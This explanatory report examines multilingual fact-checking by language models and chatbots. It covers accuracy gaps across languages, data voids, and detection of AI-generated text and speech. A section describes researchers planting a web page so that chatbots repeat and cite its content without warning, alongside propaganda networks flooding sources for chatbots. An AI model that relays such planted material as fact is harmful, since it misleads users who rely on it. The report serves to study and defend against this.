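Two large studies from 2025 asked models for verdicts without supplying evidence, so the models had to rely on memory. In one of them, *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) gave five models 61,514 professionally fact-checked claims in 30 languages. Each model had to answer "true", "false" or "no verdict".

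The accuracy figures must cover only the claims on which a model gave a verdict, because GPT-4o's accuracy of 73.3% and its "no verdict" rate of 43.0% add up to more than 100%. The last two columns below combine the two rates to show the share of all claims that each model got right and wrong.

| Model | No verdict | Accuracy of its verdicts | Right, of all claims | Wrong, of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
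| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 73.3% | 42% | 15% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.6% | 69.4% | 58% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.4% | 63.8% | 57% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.6% | 54.6% | 41% | 34% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 36.7% | 53.4% | 34% | 30% |

GPT-4o had the most accurate verdicts and the fewest wrong ones, but GPT-3.5 Turbo gave right verdicts on more claims because it abstained less.

GPT-3.5 Turbo was wrong on 49.9% of Serbian claims, 46% of Arabic ones and 41.9% of Polish ones, but on only 17.1% of German and 12.5% of Dutch claims. The amount of data in each language does not explain these differences, because *Monolingual and Multilingual Misinformation Detection for Low-Resource Languages* (Wang, Zhang and Rajtmajer, 2024) counts Arabic among seven high-resource languages and treats Dutch as low-resource.

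Part of the variation comes from the claims themselves, since fact-checkers in each country choose different ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo was wrong on 41.2% of claims stated as facts and 21.3% of those expressed as opinions. Saju and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that adjusted for several features of each claim, and the odds of a correct verdict were still 57% lower for Arabic claims and 42% lower for Polish claims than for English ones. Such a model cannot adjust for everything that makes one country's claims harder to judge than another's.

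The other study, *Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025), tested nine models on 5,000 claims in 47 languages. It used only claims that fact-checkers had rated plainly true or false. Eight of the models received each claim followed by a question such as "Is this true?" in the claim's language, as an ordinary user might ask. The ninth, OpenAI's o1-preview, received only a longer prompt that told it to act as a professional fact-checker. The researchers counted hedged replies as abstentions.

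Small models gave verdicts often but made many mistakes, while large ones were more accurate but gave far fewer verdicts. Depending on the prompt, Llama-2-7B gave a verdict on up to 88% of claims, and about 60% of those verdicts were correct. GPT-4o was right on up to 89% of the claims it judged, but it sometimes judged fewer than 40% of them. The results for GPT-4 and Llama-2-7B on Portuguese claims show this trade-off.

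| Out of 1,000 Portuguese claims | GPT-4 | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts given | 270 | 820 |
| Right verdicts | 219 | 517 |
| Wrong verdicts | 51 | 303 |

Llama gave 298 more right verdicts than GPT-4 but also 252 more wrong ones, so on balance its extra verdicts were little better than coin tosses. Qazi and colleagues worry that organisations with little money will choose the small models. Checking 1,000 claims cost less than $0.10 with Llama-2-7B, $2.22 with GPT-4o and $88.75 with o1-preview, which gave a verdict on 72% of claims and was right on 84% of those.

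Where a claim came from seems to have mattered at least as much as its language. Selective accuracy was at most 4.3% lower in Portuguese and Hindi than in English. Five models' selective accuracy was 6% to 12% lower on 1,000 claims about the Global South than on 1,000 about the Global North. GPT-4o's accuracy was only 3.9% lower, which could be due to chance. Most of the larger models also gave 22% to 28% fewer verdicts on the southern claims.

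All the models in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages do not describe current chatbots. The results are also weak evidence about chatbots that search the web. The trade-off between coverage and accuracy can still make one model look better than another, so a comparison of newer tools needs both figures for each language.

### The same claims in eight languages

The claims in those studies differed between languages, so a low score in Serbian could reflect either the language or what Serbian fact-checkers chose to check. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) removed that ambiguity by testing eight open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on the same 1,500 claims in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. They measured how strongly each model preferred the word TRUE to FALSE as its answer.

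The average AUROC was 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages, a gap of 0.046 when calculated from unrounded scores. The gap was 0.116 for Llama-3B and 0.130 for Mistral-7B, the two smallest models, but only 0.014 for Llama-70B and 0.006 for Qwen-32B. Llama-3B scored 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic, barely better than guessing. The overall average seems to omit DeepSeek-67B's Arabic score of 0.642, and including it would raise the average gap to about 0.050.

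A model may do worse in another language because it represents the facts less well in that language, or because it fails to use the information it has represented. To separate these causes, the researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on each model's activations to tell true claims from false ones. They compared the probe's AUROC with that of the model's own verdict.

| | Probe | Model's own verdict | Lost between the two |
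|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.935 | 0.870 | 0.066 |
| Other languages | 0.910 | 0.823 | 0.086 |
| Difference | 0.026 | 0.046 | 0.021 |

Slightly more than half of the gap, 0.026, comes from weaker information inside the model. The other 0.021 arises because the model's final step, which turns activations into an answer, uses that information less outside English. The figures do not add up exactly because of rounding.

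Ahmad and colleagues' method for correcting the second part, RoSh, moves and rotates the activations so that they line up with the English ones. If **h** is the list of activations for a claim, **μ** the average for its language and **μ**ₑₙ the English average, the corrected activations are:

(**h** − **μ**)**R** + **μ**ₑₙ

**R** is the rotation that brings the activations for a set of translated claims closest to those for their English versions. In a simplified example, a model's activations are three numbers, and it uses the first to classify claims as true or false. True and false claims differ in the first number in English but in the second in Arabic, so the model's Arabic verdicts are no better than chance. Rotating the Arabic activations moves the difference to the first number. A rotation cannot add or delete information, so any improvement must come from information the model already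 had.

RoSh closed 75% of the gap on average and raised Llama-3B's Arabic score from 0.523 to 0.841. A more flexible transformation, which could also stretch and flatten the activations, made the models perform worse than no correction. RoSh requires access to a model's internals, so a company or newsroom that runs an open model could apply it, but a chatbot's user could not. In this study, it also required 750 claims paired with their English versions.

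Testing the same claims in each language isolates the effect of language, but it excludes the local knowledge that real claims require. Ahmad and colleagues built all 1,500 of their claims from 18 sentence templates, such as "S and O are twin cities" and "S shares border with O", although they describe the claims as a mixture of fact-checked news and encyclopaedic facts. Twin cities, borders and official languages account for 73% of the claims. A model may have learned such facts from English text and be able to use them in Polish, but it probably could not have learned from English text who awarded the contract for a village road.

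The translations are also imperfect. The templates do not adjust Polish nouns to fit the grammar of the sentence, which may make Polish results worse than they would be with natural text. None of the eight languages is nearly as short of data as Yoruba. The 0.046 therefore measures the loss from language alone, in fairly large languages and on well-documented facts. The loss on real claims in Yoruba could be much greater.

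### Degraded evidence and translation into English

A model given evidence depends less on memory but still has to understand what it reads. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) tested this with 190 claims in each of English, German, Greek and Romanian. The evidence for each claim was a fact-checker's article from which a language model had removed any sentence that gave away the verdict. Two small, older models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then labelled each claim "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence".

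Shah also had GPT-4o mini translate the Greek and Romanian claims into English. The last column below shows how much of the shortfall from English translation recovered.

| Model and language | Original language | Translated | English claims | Shortfall recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Greek | 24.7% | 64.2% | 80.0% | 71% |
| Llama, Romanian | 17.9% | 50.5% | 80.0% | 53% |
| Qwen, Greek | 46.8% | 51.1% | 58.4% | 36% |
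| Qwen, Romanian | 34.2% | 42.6% | 58.4% | 35% |

Translation helped in every case, and it helped Llama much more than Qwen. But the claims differed between languages, so some of the shortfall may come from some claims being harder, which translation could not fix.

The accuracy figures need some care because none of the claims was true and Shah counted an answer as right only if it was "refuted", so a model that called everything refuted would have scored 100%. Shah also states that the figures cover only refuted claims, but the percentages correspond to whole numbers of claims out of all 190. Llama's German score of 70.5%, for example, is 134 out of 190, although only 109 of the German claims were refuted. German is therefore hard to compare with the other three languages, where the problem is smaller because 161 to 181 of the claims were refuted.

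Shah degraded the evidence by deleting sentences at random, deleting the sentences most similar to the claim, swapping sentences for unrelated ones, or altering details in the most relevant sentences. Each method affected either 40% or 70% of the targeted sentences. Altering details did the most damage, reducing Llama's score on English claims from 80.0% to 16.8% at the 70% level. Some of that drop may be reasonable, since a model that follows altered evidence should no longer call the claim refuted.

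Shah reports that the gap between well-resourced and less-resourced languages grew as the evidence got worse. That cannot be true of Llama under the harshest alteration, which cut its English score to 16.8%. The gap between English and Romanian could then be at most 16.8 points, compared with 62 points on clean evidence. The study shows that good evidence in English does not protect a small model from misleading edits, but it gives weak support for the claim that such edits do more harm in less-resourced languages.

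Other work supports translation, particularly for matching. *UWBa at SemEval-2025 Task 7* (2025) describes a matching system that used only English translations because multilingual models had done worse with the original posts in early tests. *MultiMind at SemEval-2025 Task 7* cites a comparison of seven language models in 20 languages, in which translating into English notably improved matching for low-resource languages. It also cites a study with a contrary result, in which five models tested in five languages did better at fact-checking in the low-resource languages.

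Translation adds errors, especially in the informal text where rumours spread. When Hyben and colleagues inspected 150 translations of informal posts involving Czech, Slovak and Polish, they found problems in 32, compared with 17 out of 150 for English, German and French. For formal text, the counts were 13 and 9. Some errors affected names, as when the software translated the name of the band Judas Priest literally. A similar mistake with the village official's name could lead the search to the wrong person.

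It therefore makes sense to translate a claim into English for the software but keep names in their original spelling, search in both languages, and have a speaker of the original language compare the translation with the post. Wang and colleagues add that many people mix languages within a single message, which can create meanings that neither language has on its own. Translation also doesn't help check a claim if nobody has written down the evidence.

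### Election questions in English and Spanish

The tests so far mostly used older or small models. In June 2026, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies disinformation and extremism, tested six recent chatbots with web search enabled (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). They asked each chatbot 20 questions about each of ten US states, in English and Spanish, giving 2,400 responses. Fifteen questions per state were about voting procedures, such as registration and postal ballots. The other five contained false or misleading claims about elections.

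For the procedural questions, the researchers compiled full answers from official sources and compared the chatbots' responses with them. They rated 71% of English responses as accurate and complete, but only 55% of Spanish ones. Every chatbot did worse in Spanish. GPT-5.5 dropped from 89% in English to 82% in Spanish, and Meta's Muse Spark dropped from 61% to 38%.

Omissions caused nearly two-thirds of the drop. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones but more often left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline or the option of a provisional ballot. The share of responses with outdated or wrong information also rose, from 12% in English to 18% in Spanish. Only 42% of Spanish responses about whether people can vote by post in a given state were complete, 35 points fewer than in English. Some Spanish answers translated electoral terms too literally and confused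 polling places with county election offices.

Part of the problem may be that the chatbots sometimes answer without searching. Across both languages, only about a third of procedural answers without citations were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. A user can look for links and, if there are none, ask the chatbot to search official sources. A general shortage of Spanish text is an unlikely explanation, since Spanish has one of the largest shares of the web. The chatbots also cited a similar mix of sources in both languages.

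The language gap almost disappeared when the question contained a false claim, with the chatbots refuting 91% of these claims in English and 89% in Spanish. Journalists and officials had already debunked many of these claims, and the chatbots did better on specific past fraud claims than on vaguer ones. On one question about ballot harvesting (the collection of other people's ballots) in North Carolina, five of the six chatbots failed to refute the claim. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that the good results may not extend to new or very local claims, which would include the accusation against the village official.

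Another audit did find a large gap between languages on false news claims. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading chatbots in seven languages for NewsGuard, which rates news sources. In Russian and Chinese, more than half of responses contained a false claim or failed to answer. Both languages have plenty of text, so the quality of the text chatbots find in a language can matter as much as the quantity.

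The election figures cover difficult cases at one point in time. The researchers chose the ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute, and asked each question only once. They reached five of the six chatbots through developers' interfaces, which may lack safeguards that the public apps have. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT now had voting information compiled with state and local election officials, available "across languages". The June test therefore does not show how ChatGPT performed in the weeks before the November election.

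## Checking a claim when little has been written about it

With web search, a model can check a claim about the village official even if its training data didn't cover the official, but only if someone has published reliable information and the search finds it. Both are usually true for a head of state. For an obscure person, the search may find only the accusation, and an answer based on that page can be worse than one given without searching.

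### How much search helps with rare facts

On PopQA, *When Not to Trust Language Models* found that retrieval helped significantly with less popular facts, while using larger models mainly helped with popular ones. Retrieving only when necessary gave the best results, which implies that retrieved text sometimes leads a model to answer wrongly when it would have been right from memory. *When to Retrieve* (2024) also concludes that models often do better answering the most popular questions from memory, because search systems are imperfect.

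Even with search, rare subjects remain harder than common ones. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tested a system with retrieval on questions that combine text and pictures. It correctly answered 70.1% of questions about the more popular half of subjects and 44.9% about the less popular half. The researchers added about 140 million passages generated from Wikidata and lookups in Google's database of facts. Accuracy rose to 52.7% on the less popular half and 71.4% on the more popular half. The paper reports that the gap shrank by 55%, but its figures show a fall from 25.2 points to 18.7, or 26%. More reference data helped, but it could only help with subjects that already had an entry somewhere.

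### Pages that a search misses

A reliable page is no use if the search overlooks it. Many search systems built for language models rank documents by numerical closeness to the query, as fact-check matching software does. Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *With Argus Eyes*, measured how often such systems miss a relevant subject. For each subject, they used related topics as queries, such as Romanesque architecture for a St Martin's Church. They mixed the opening paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia page with 799 unrelated ones and checked whether it came in the top 50:

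retrieval score = queries that put the subject in the top 50 / all queries for that subject

A church that ranks in the top 50 for two of its ten related topics scores 0.2. Contriever, a widely used system, averaged about 0.11, compared with 0.06 for picking 50 of the 800 paragraphs at random. Newer systems did much better. The test was harder than looking up a subject by name because the queries did not name the subject. The researchers did not compare famous subjects with obscure ones.

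*RPDR* (2026) found that search models confuse rare names that differ only in small details. The models match on the common part of a name, such as "John", because the distinctive part seldom appeared in their training data. Shared names are also more common among obscure subjects. Braslavski and colleagues counted 3,293 non-unique names among the 40,914 rivers with an English Wikipedia page, including eight Colorado Rivers. A search for the official should therefore include the village and the office held, and the checker should confirm that each result is about the right person.

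### How data voids arise and who fills them

Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" in 2018. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) gives the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Search engines reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but those on the first page were mostly pages that weather, property and directory services generate for every town in the country. Anyone who built a website about the town and did a little search optimisation could have got it onto that first page. On Bing, fewer than 3% of queries led to a second page of results.

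A void like this does little harm until people search for the name. Manipulators therefore publish a page and prompt people to search for the name, for example by mentioning it on talk radio. People who then find the page tend to trust it because they feel they discovered it themselves.

News can also create a sudden demand for information that does not exist yet. Few people had searched for Sutherland Springs, another small Texas town, before a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit were linking the town and the gunman to "Antifa", and their claim reached the first page of search results. Newsweek then ran a headline that attributed the claim to far-right media, but search engines cut off the attribution.

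Reporters soon filled that void because the shooting was national news. Golebiewski and boyd point out that removing a false page is no substitute for such reporting, because another false page can take its place if nothing better exists.

Chatbots make it harder to notice that little has been written about a claim. Search results show when the only sources are obscure blogs and forums, but a chatbot turns those sources into a fluent answer. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro on harmless invented claims about which little or nothing else existed. The chatbots used or cited content from a single planted page in 29.6% of responses and only listed its link in another 1.4%. Only 26.8% of the responses that used or cited the content carried a warning, so about 22% of all responses (0.296 × 0.732) used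 or cited it without one.

The planted page succeeded only slightly less often when the questions were sceptical, and the researchers found no large differences between chatbots. These rates apply to people who already ask about the planted claim, as someone who had just received the voice note about the official would.

### Deliberate targeting or a lack of anything better

Researchers disagree about why chatbots sometimes repeat state propaganda. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers to relevant questions. It suggested that the network was "grooming" chatbots by flooding the web with text for them to learn from or find.

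Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested this explanation by putting 13 questions to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries. Only 5% of the 416 responses supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. How often the chatbots cited these sites depended heavily on how obscure the question was.

| Type of question | Responses | Responses citing Pravda |
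|---|---|---|
| Well-known claims, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
| Questions taken from NewsGuard's report | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Details found only in Pravda stories, such as 13 weapons laboratories in Armenia | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

Alyukov and colleagues argue that if grooming had worked, the chatbots would have cited Pravda on all kinds of questions. They conclude that the chatbots cited it because nothing better covered the details. But they asked only 13 questions, so a few unusual ones could have shaped the pattern. The citations also don't explain most of the false answers. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 responses that supported a false claim but never cited Pravda, while Copilot gave 28 of the 34 responses that cited it. Gemini's errors may have come from other pages, its training text or hallucination.

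In *AI and Data Voids* (2025), NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi argues that propagandists exploit such gaps. According to NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, the Pravda network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 to spread 207 false claims, or about 17,000 per claim. Alyukov and colleagues reply that the network mass-translates pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject, which it would not do if it were targeting gaps. But a network that republishes everything will fill many gaps without targeting them, so both explanations can be true.

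The remedy depends on the cause. Developers can block a known propaganda network, but that would not stop a chatbot from repeating an accusation from an unknown local blog. Only reliable information about the road contract would give the chatbot something better to cite.

### Before and after a fact-check

Little has been written about very recent claims, even when they concern famous people. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over that year, chatbots began to search the web and declined fewer questions. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that these changes also made some answers more useful and accurate.

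NewsGuard tests claims in the month they are spreading, and warns that repeating its tests later may give different results because debunks have since appeared. Some of its prompts imitate a propagandist seeking help, so the 35% error rate does not represent ordinary use.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) tested the effect of timing more directly. Its staff asked chatbots about false claims and misleading images before and after publishing fact-checks of them. Over five months they recorded 39 major errors. Chatbots corrected some within days but persisted with others, as these five cases show.

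| Item | Wrong before the fact-check | Wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok, ChatGPT | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Video of a 2025 march, said to show one in May 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Fake image of a human chain at an Iranian power plant | ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok |
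| Fake image of a moon crater with Earth behind it | ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro | None recorded |
| AI-generated video of a cost-of-living protest | Grok | Grok |

The recorded errors in these cases fell from 15 to five, but Grok made a new error after one fact-check. It had first attributed an invented remark to Zohran Mamdani, and later denied that he was mayor of New York.

Full Fact's articles may not have caused all of the improvement. Other outlets may have covered the same claims, developers may have updated their models, and a chatbot can answer differently from one day to the next. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but in a handful of cases the chatbots were clearly inconsistent. Some also presented outdated information as current, or one UK nation's rules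 as applying in all four. A checker should therefore record the date of every answer and ask again later.

Every claim in the before-and-after test was prominent enough to attract a national fact-checker. For the village official, there may never be an "after".

### Falsehoods that someone had already debunked

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment with NewsGuard, reports a more favourable result. Researchers wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies, and put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access. On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

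The chatbots also did better than ordinary search results. It was less common for a chatbot to leave a false story unchallenged than for every relevant link on a search engine's first page to repeat it. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about cases where the only debunk was in Turkish and the chatbot had found and summarised it. One good page in any language can therefore be enough, which helps with little-documented subjects.

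But these falsehoods were better documented than most claims about obscure people. NewsGuard had already fact-checked all 15, and each had spread on both websites and social media. The earliest dated from December 2025, so reporters had up to seven months to investigate them before the test in mid-July. The monastery was also a UNESCO World Heritage Site, and the attack on it was major news. The experiment shows that chatbots can often find and use a correction, but it did not test what they do when nobody has written one. Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich told NPR about a working paper that found AI tools give inaccurate information more often where reliable sources are scarce and questionable ones are plentiful.

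Other research supports the idea that good evidence matters more than a better model. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes tests in which models relying on memory scored 0.1 to 0.3 out of 1 on a measure that gives every type of verdict equal weight. Reasoning added just 0.06, and built-in web search was not enough either. The models improved most when they were given high-quality evidence selected by people. Someone has to produce that evidence first, just as the search tool for rare diseases needed a written profile of each disease.

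### Wikipedia in small languages

A search often leads first to Wikipedia, but Wikipedia covers obscure subjects thinly. Of the 426,449 rivers that Braslavski and colleagues found in Wikidata, fewer than 10% had an English Wikipedia page, and more than half of those pages were unfinished "stubs". Nearly three-quarters of the Chinese Wikipedia pages on these rivers were also stubs.

In some small languages, the pages that exist are unreliable because people who cannot read them produced them with machine translation. MIT Technology Review reported in September 2025 that volunteers on four African-language editions of Wikipedia estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. Kenneth Wehr, who ran the Greenlandic edition, found that people who did not speak the language had written almost all of it. He deleted most of the articles and eventually asked for the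 edition to be closed, and Wikipedia's language committee agreed.

Poor machine translations on Wikipedia can make later translation programs worse. Wikipedia supplies much of the training text available in many small languages, so a new program may learn the mistakes of earlier ones and repeat them in new articles. These translations also mislead fact-checkers. If a Yoruba article is a translation of an English one, their agreement is no evidence that either is right. A Yoruba speaker can judge whether the text reads naturally, and the article's edit history shows who added it and when.

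### Tracing sources and recording what remains unknown

A checker who gets an answer about the official should open every page it cites. A Washington University in St. Louis study, reported by NPR, found that the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries. Caulfield also suggests telling the chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again, which in his experience usually improves the answer.

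The next step is to find out where each page got its information. If ten pages repeat the voice note, they count as one source, and the checker still has to ask who made the recording and how that person knew about the contract. A second source is independent only if its author could have learned the facts without the first. An award notice or a losing bidder's testimony would qualify, but a blog that links to the voice note would not.

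If an official is accused of awarding a village road contract to a cousin's company, much of the evidence is likely to be offline. Council minutes, tender documents and payment records may show who awarded the contract and to whom, and a company register may name the contractor's owners. Residents can say whether the owner is the official's cousin. Some of them will have a stake in the dispute, so agreement between people on opposite sides is stronger evidence than agreement among friends. The official should also have a chance to reply.

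Finding nothing online means different things for different people. Suppose a checker initially thinks an accusation is as likely to be true as false, and that no reliable outlet would report it if it were false. If it were true of a head of state, there might be a 95% chance that a reliable outlet had reported it. Finding no report then lowers the probability that it is true to:

0.05 / (0.05 + 1) = 4.8%

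For the village official, the chance of a report might be only 2% even if the accusation were true. The same empty search then leaves the probability almost unchanged:

0.98 / (0.98 + 1) = 49.5%

A chatbot may reply "I found no evidence for this" both to an accusation against a head of state and to one against a little-documented official. The reply is a good reason to doubt the accusation against the head of state, but almost no reason to doubt the one against the official. A checker who turned it into a verdict of "false" in the official's case could clear someone who is guilty.

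When neither the records nor the people consulted can settle a claim, the right result is "not established". The entry should list the searches, with their dates and languages, the records and people consulted, and what would settle the claim, such as the contractor's ownership papers. "Not established" should be a separate category from "false" and "partly true", so that matching software does not later attach the wrong verdict to a similar claim.

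When little has been written about a claim, publishing what the checker did establish can help fill the gap. *Combating Misinformation in the Arab World* recommends that credible sources in several languages link to one another, so that their pages rank higher in search results and they can respond quickly. But Golebiewski and boyd warn that even a headline denying a rumour can spread it. If only a few people have heard the accusation and the checker cannot establish it, it may be better to reply privately to whoever asked and keep the record on file.

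## Testing whether text, speech or video was made by AI

A checker who cannot confirm the accusation against the village official can still test whether the attached voice note is genuine. Detection software doesn't need any information about the official to do this, and similar tools exist for text and video. These detectors often fail on unfamiliar material, but the amount of data in a language explains only a small part of the failures. The program that made the fake and the recording conditions usually matter more.

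### How a detector draws its boundary

To train a detector on labelled examples, developers first use a program to turn each one into a list of numbers. For speech, the program is often a large model that has already learned from many hours of unlabelled recordings. Kim, Um and Kim (2026), in *Language Orthogonalization for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Audio Deepfake Detection*, describe each recording with 2,048 numbers. Training then finds a weight *w* for each number *x*, so that the total is high for fakes and low for genuine recordings:

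score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

The constant *b* shifts every score by the same amount. The boundary lies where the score equals the detector's threshold.

During training, a detector can learn to rely on any difference that separates genuine examples from fakes, even one unrelated to AI. If most genuine recordings contain background noise and most fakes are clean, a detector can do well by treating clean sound as a sign of a fake.

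Suppose a detector scores recordings only on how clean the background is. The genuine training examples score between 1 and 4 and the fakes between 6 and 9, so training puts the boundary at 5. The official's phone has a noise filter, so a genuine voice note scores 7 and causes a false alarm. A forger plays a fake through a loudspeaker in a busy room and re-records it, so it scores 3 and the detector misses it.

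A new language can cause either kind of error. Kim and colleagues found that speech models group recordings by language and by region, and that genuine and fake speech both carry these traits. A new language can therefore shift genuine and fake recordings in the same direction. If they shift towards what the detector classes as fake, it catches more fakes but also flags more genuine speech, so a high detection rate in a small language may be a sign of more false alarms.

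### Text in 78 languages

*BLUFF* (Lucas, Murtagh-White and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of text detection across languages. Its dataset has 201,279 samples in 78 languages, of which it classes 20 as high-resource and 58 as low-resource. The researchers collected 122,836 human-written samples in 57 languages, mainly from fact-checking organisations, and used 19 language models to produce the other 78,443. Each text is human-written, machine-written, machine-translated, or written by a person and a model together.

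The researchers measured performance with macro-F1. For each category, precision *P* is the share of items given a label that deserve it, and recall *R* is the share of items deserving the label that receive it. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

With 90% precision and 60% recall, F1 is 72%. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one.

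BLUFF covers two tasks, telling true news from false and telling human text from machine text. Each task has a version with two categories and a harder one with more. For detectors that the researchers trained on labelled examples, the table shows how many points lower the scores were in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. A minus sign means the detectors scored higher in low-resource languages.

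| Task | Average loss, tested on new languages | Worst loss, tested on new languages | Average loss, trained on all languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| True or false news | 9.9 | 18.5 | 3.7 |
| Truth and authorship of news, eight categories | 12.9 | 25.3 | −2.9 |
| Human or machine text | 5.4 | 12.4 | −4.7 |
| Four types of authorship | 19.2 | 24.8 | −3.7 |

The largest loss, 25.3 points, comes from one model, XLM-100, on the eight-category news task, and is a poor guide to how well software recognises AI-written text. When detectors only had to decide whether a human or a machine wrote a text, the average loss was 5.4 points, and it disappeared when they had training examples in every language.

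That reversal is less impressive than it looks, because the human-written samples cover only 38 of the 58 low-resource languages. All the texts in the other 20 are machine-generated, so a detector trained on all the languages could classify them correctly just by recognising the language. Nobody can measure false alarms in those 20 languages without human-written text. Lucas and colleagues also acknowledge that their human-written samples come largely from Europe and South Asia and under-represent African languages.

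Changing the source lowered the scores of true-or-false news detectors more than changing the language did. In tests on 28 outside collections, the best detector, mDeBERTa, fell from 98.3% to 65.1% in high-resource languages and from 90.4% to 59.5% in low-resource ones. Both drops were more than 30 points, while the gap between the two groups of languages was 6 to 8 points.

Small chatbots do little better than guessing when asked whether a text is AI-written, in any language. Seven open models with up to 8 billion parameters, given only instructions, scored between 46% and 65%, where guessing gives about 50%.

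### False alarms for people writing in a second language

The best-known evidence of false alarms concerns English. In *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays people wrote for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors flagged 61% of these essays as AI-written, compared with about 5% of essays by American eighth-graders.

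Many detectors of that period measured how predictable each word was, because language models tend to choose likely words. People with a smaller vocabulary also write more predictably. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the share flagged as AI-written fell to about 12%.

Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting ChatGPT-Generated Essays in a Large-Scale Writing Assessment*, later built detectors for essays from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools. These detectors were almost perfectly accurate and showed no bias against non-native speakers. This is compatible with the earlier result because Jiang, Hao and colleagues trained their detectors on the kind of writing they tested. The 61% describes general-purpose detectors from early 2023 and should not be quoted as the error rate of a current product. A checker still has good reason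 not to treat a detector's alarm as proof when the official's denial is in careful second-language English.

### Fake speech in 66 languages

In *When Spoof Detectors Travel*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) generated 2,732 hours of fake speech in 66 languages and ran 11 publicly available detectors on it. They call a language low-resource if Common Voice, a public collection of donated recordings, has less than 100 hours of people reading set sentences in that language. By this measure, 45 of the 66 are low-resource. Swahili is the only African language among the 66.

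The researchers set each detector's threshold at its equal error rate on six existing collections of genuine and fake speech. They then applied that threshold to every language, as a user with no local test data would have to. The table gives the share of fakes that three of the detectors flagged.

| Language | SSL-AASIST | AASIST3 | ResCapsGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 10.6% | 93.3% | 13.3% |
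| Spanish | 0.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Swahili | 9.7% | 99.6% | 49.9% |
| Icelandic | 0.7% | 100.0% | 41.4% |
| Welsh | 91.7% | 0.2% | 92.0% |
| Chechen | 99.7% | 99.9% | 2.8% |

The detector SSL-AASIST caught about 11% of the fakes in English and over 99% in Chechen. The hardest languages also differed between detectors. AASIST3 missed almost every Welsh fake, while the other two caught more than 90% of them. ResCapsGuard did worst in Chechen, where the others were nearly perfect.

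On average, ten of the 11 detectors tested by Borodin and colleagues flagged a larger share of fakes in the 45 low-resource languages than in all 66 languages together, by about 3 to 5 percentage points. Yet they write that several detectors degrade noticeably in low-resource languages. SSL-AASIST flagged an average of 50% of fakes in the low-resource languages, which implies about 36% in the other 21.

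One possible reason is that the fakes in small languages were cruder. The 24 speech synthesisers in the study range from eSpeak NG, which does not use a neural network, to recent voice-cloning programs, and few of them cover many languages. The English fakes came from four synthesisers and the Chechen fakes from one. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2025) note in *SpeechFake* that most speech generators mainly support English or Chinese. Borodin and colleagues did not rate the quality of their fakes, so this explanation is untested. If it is right, detection rates in small languages will fall as better voice-cloning programs add those languages.

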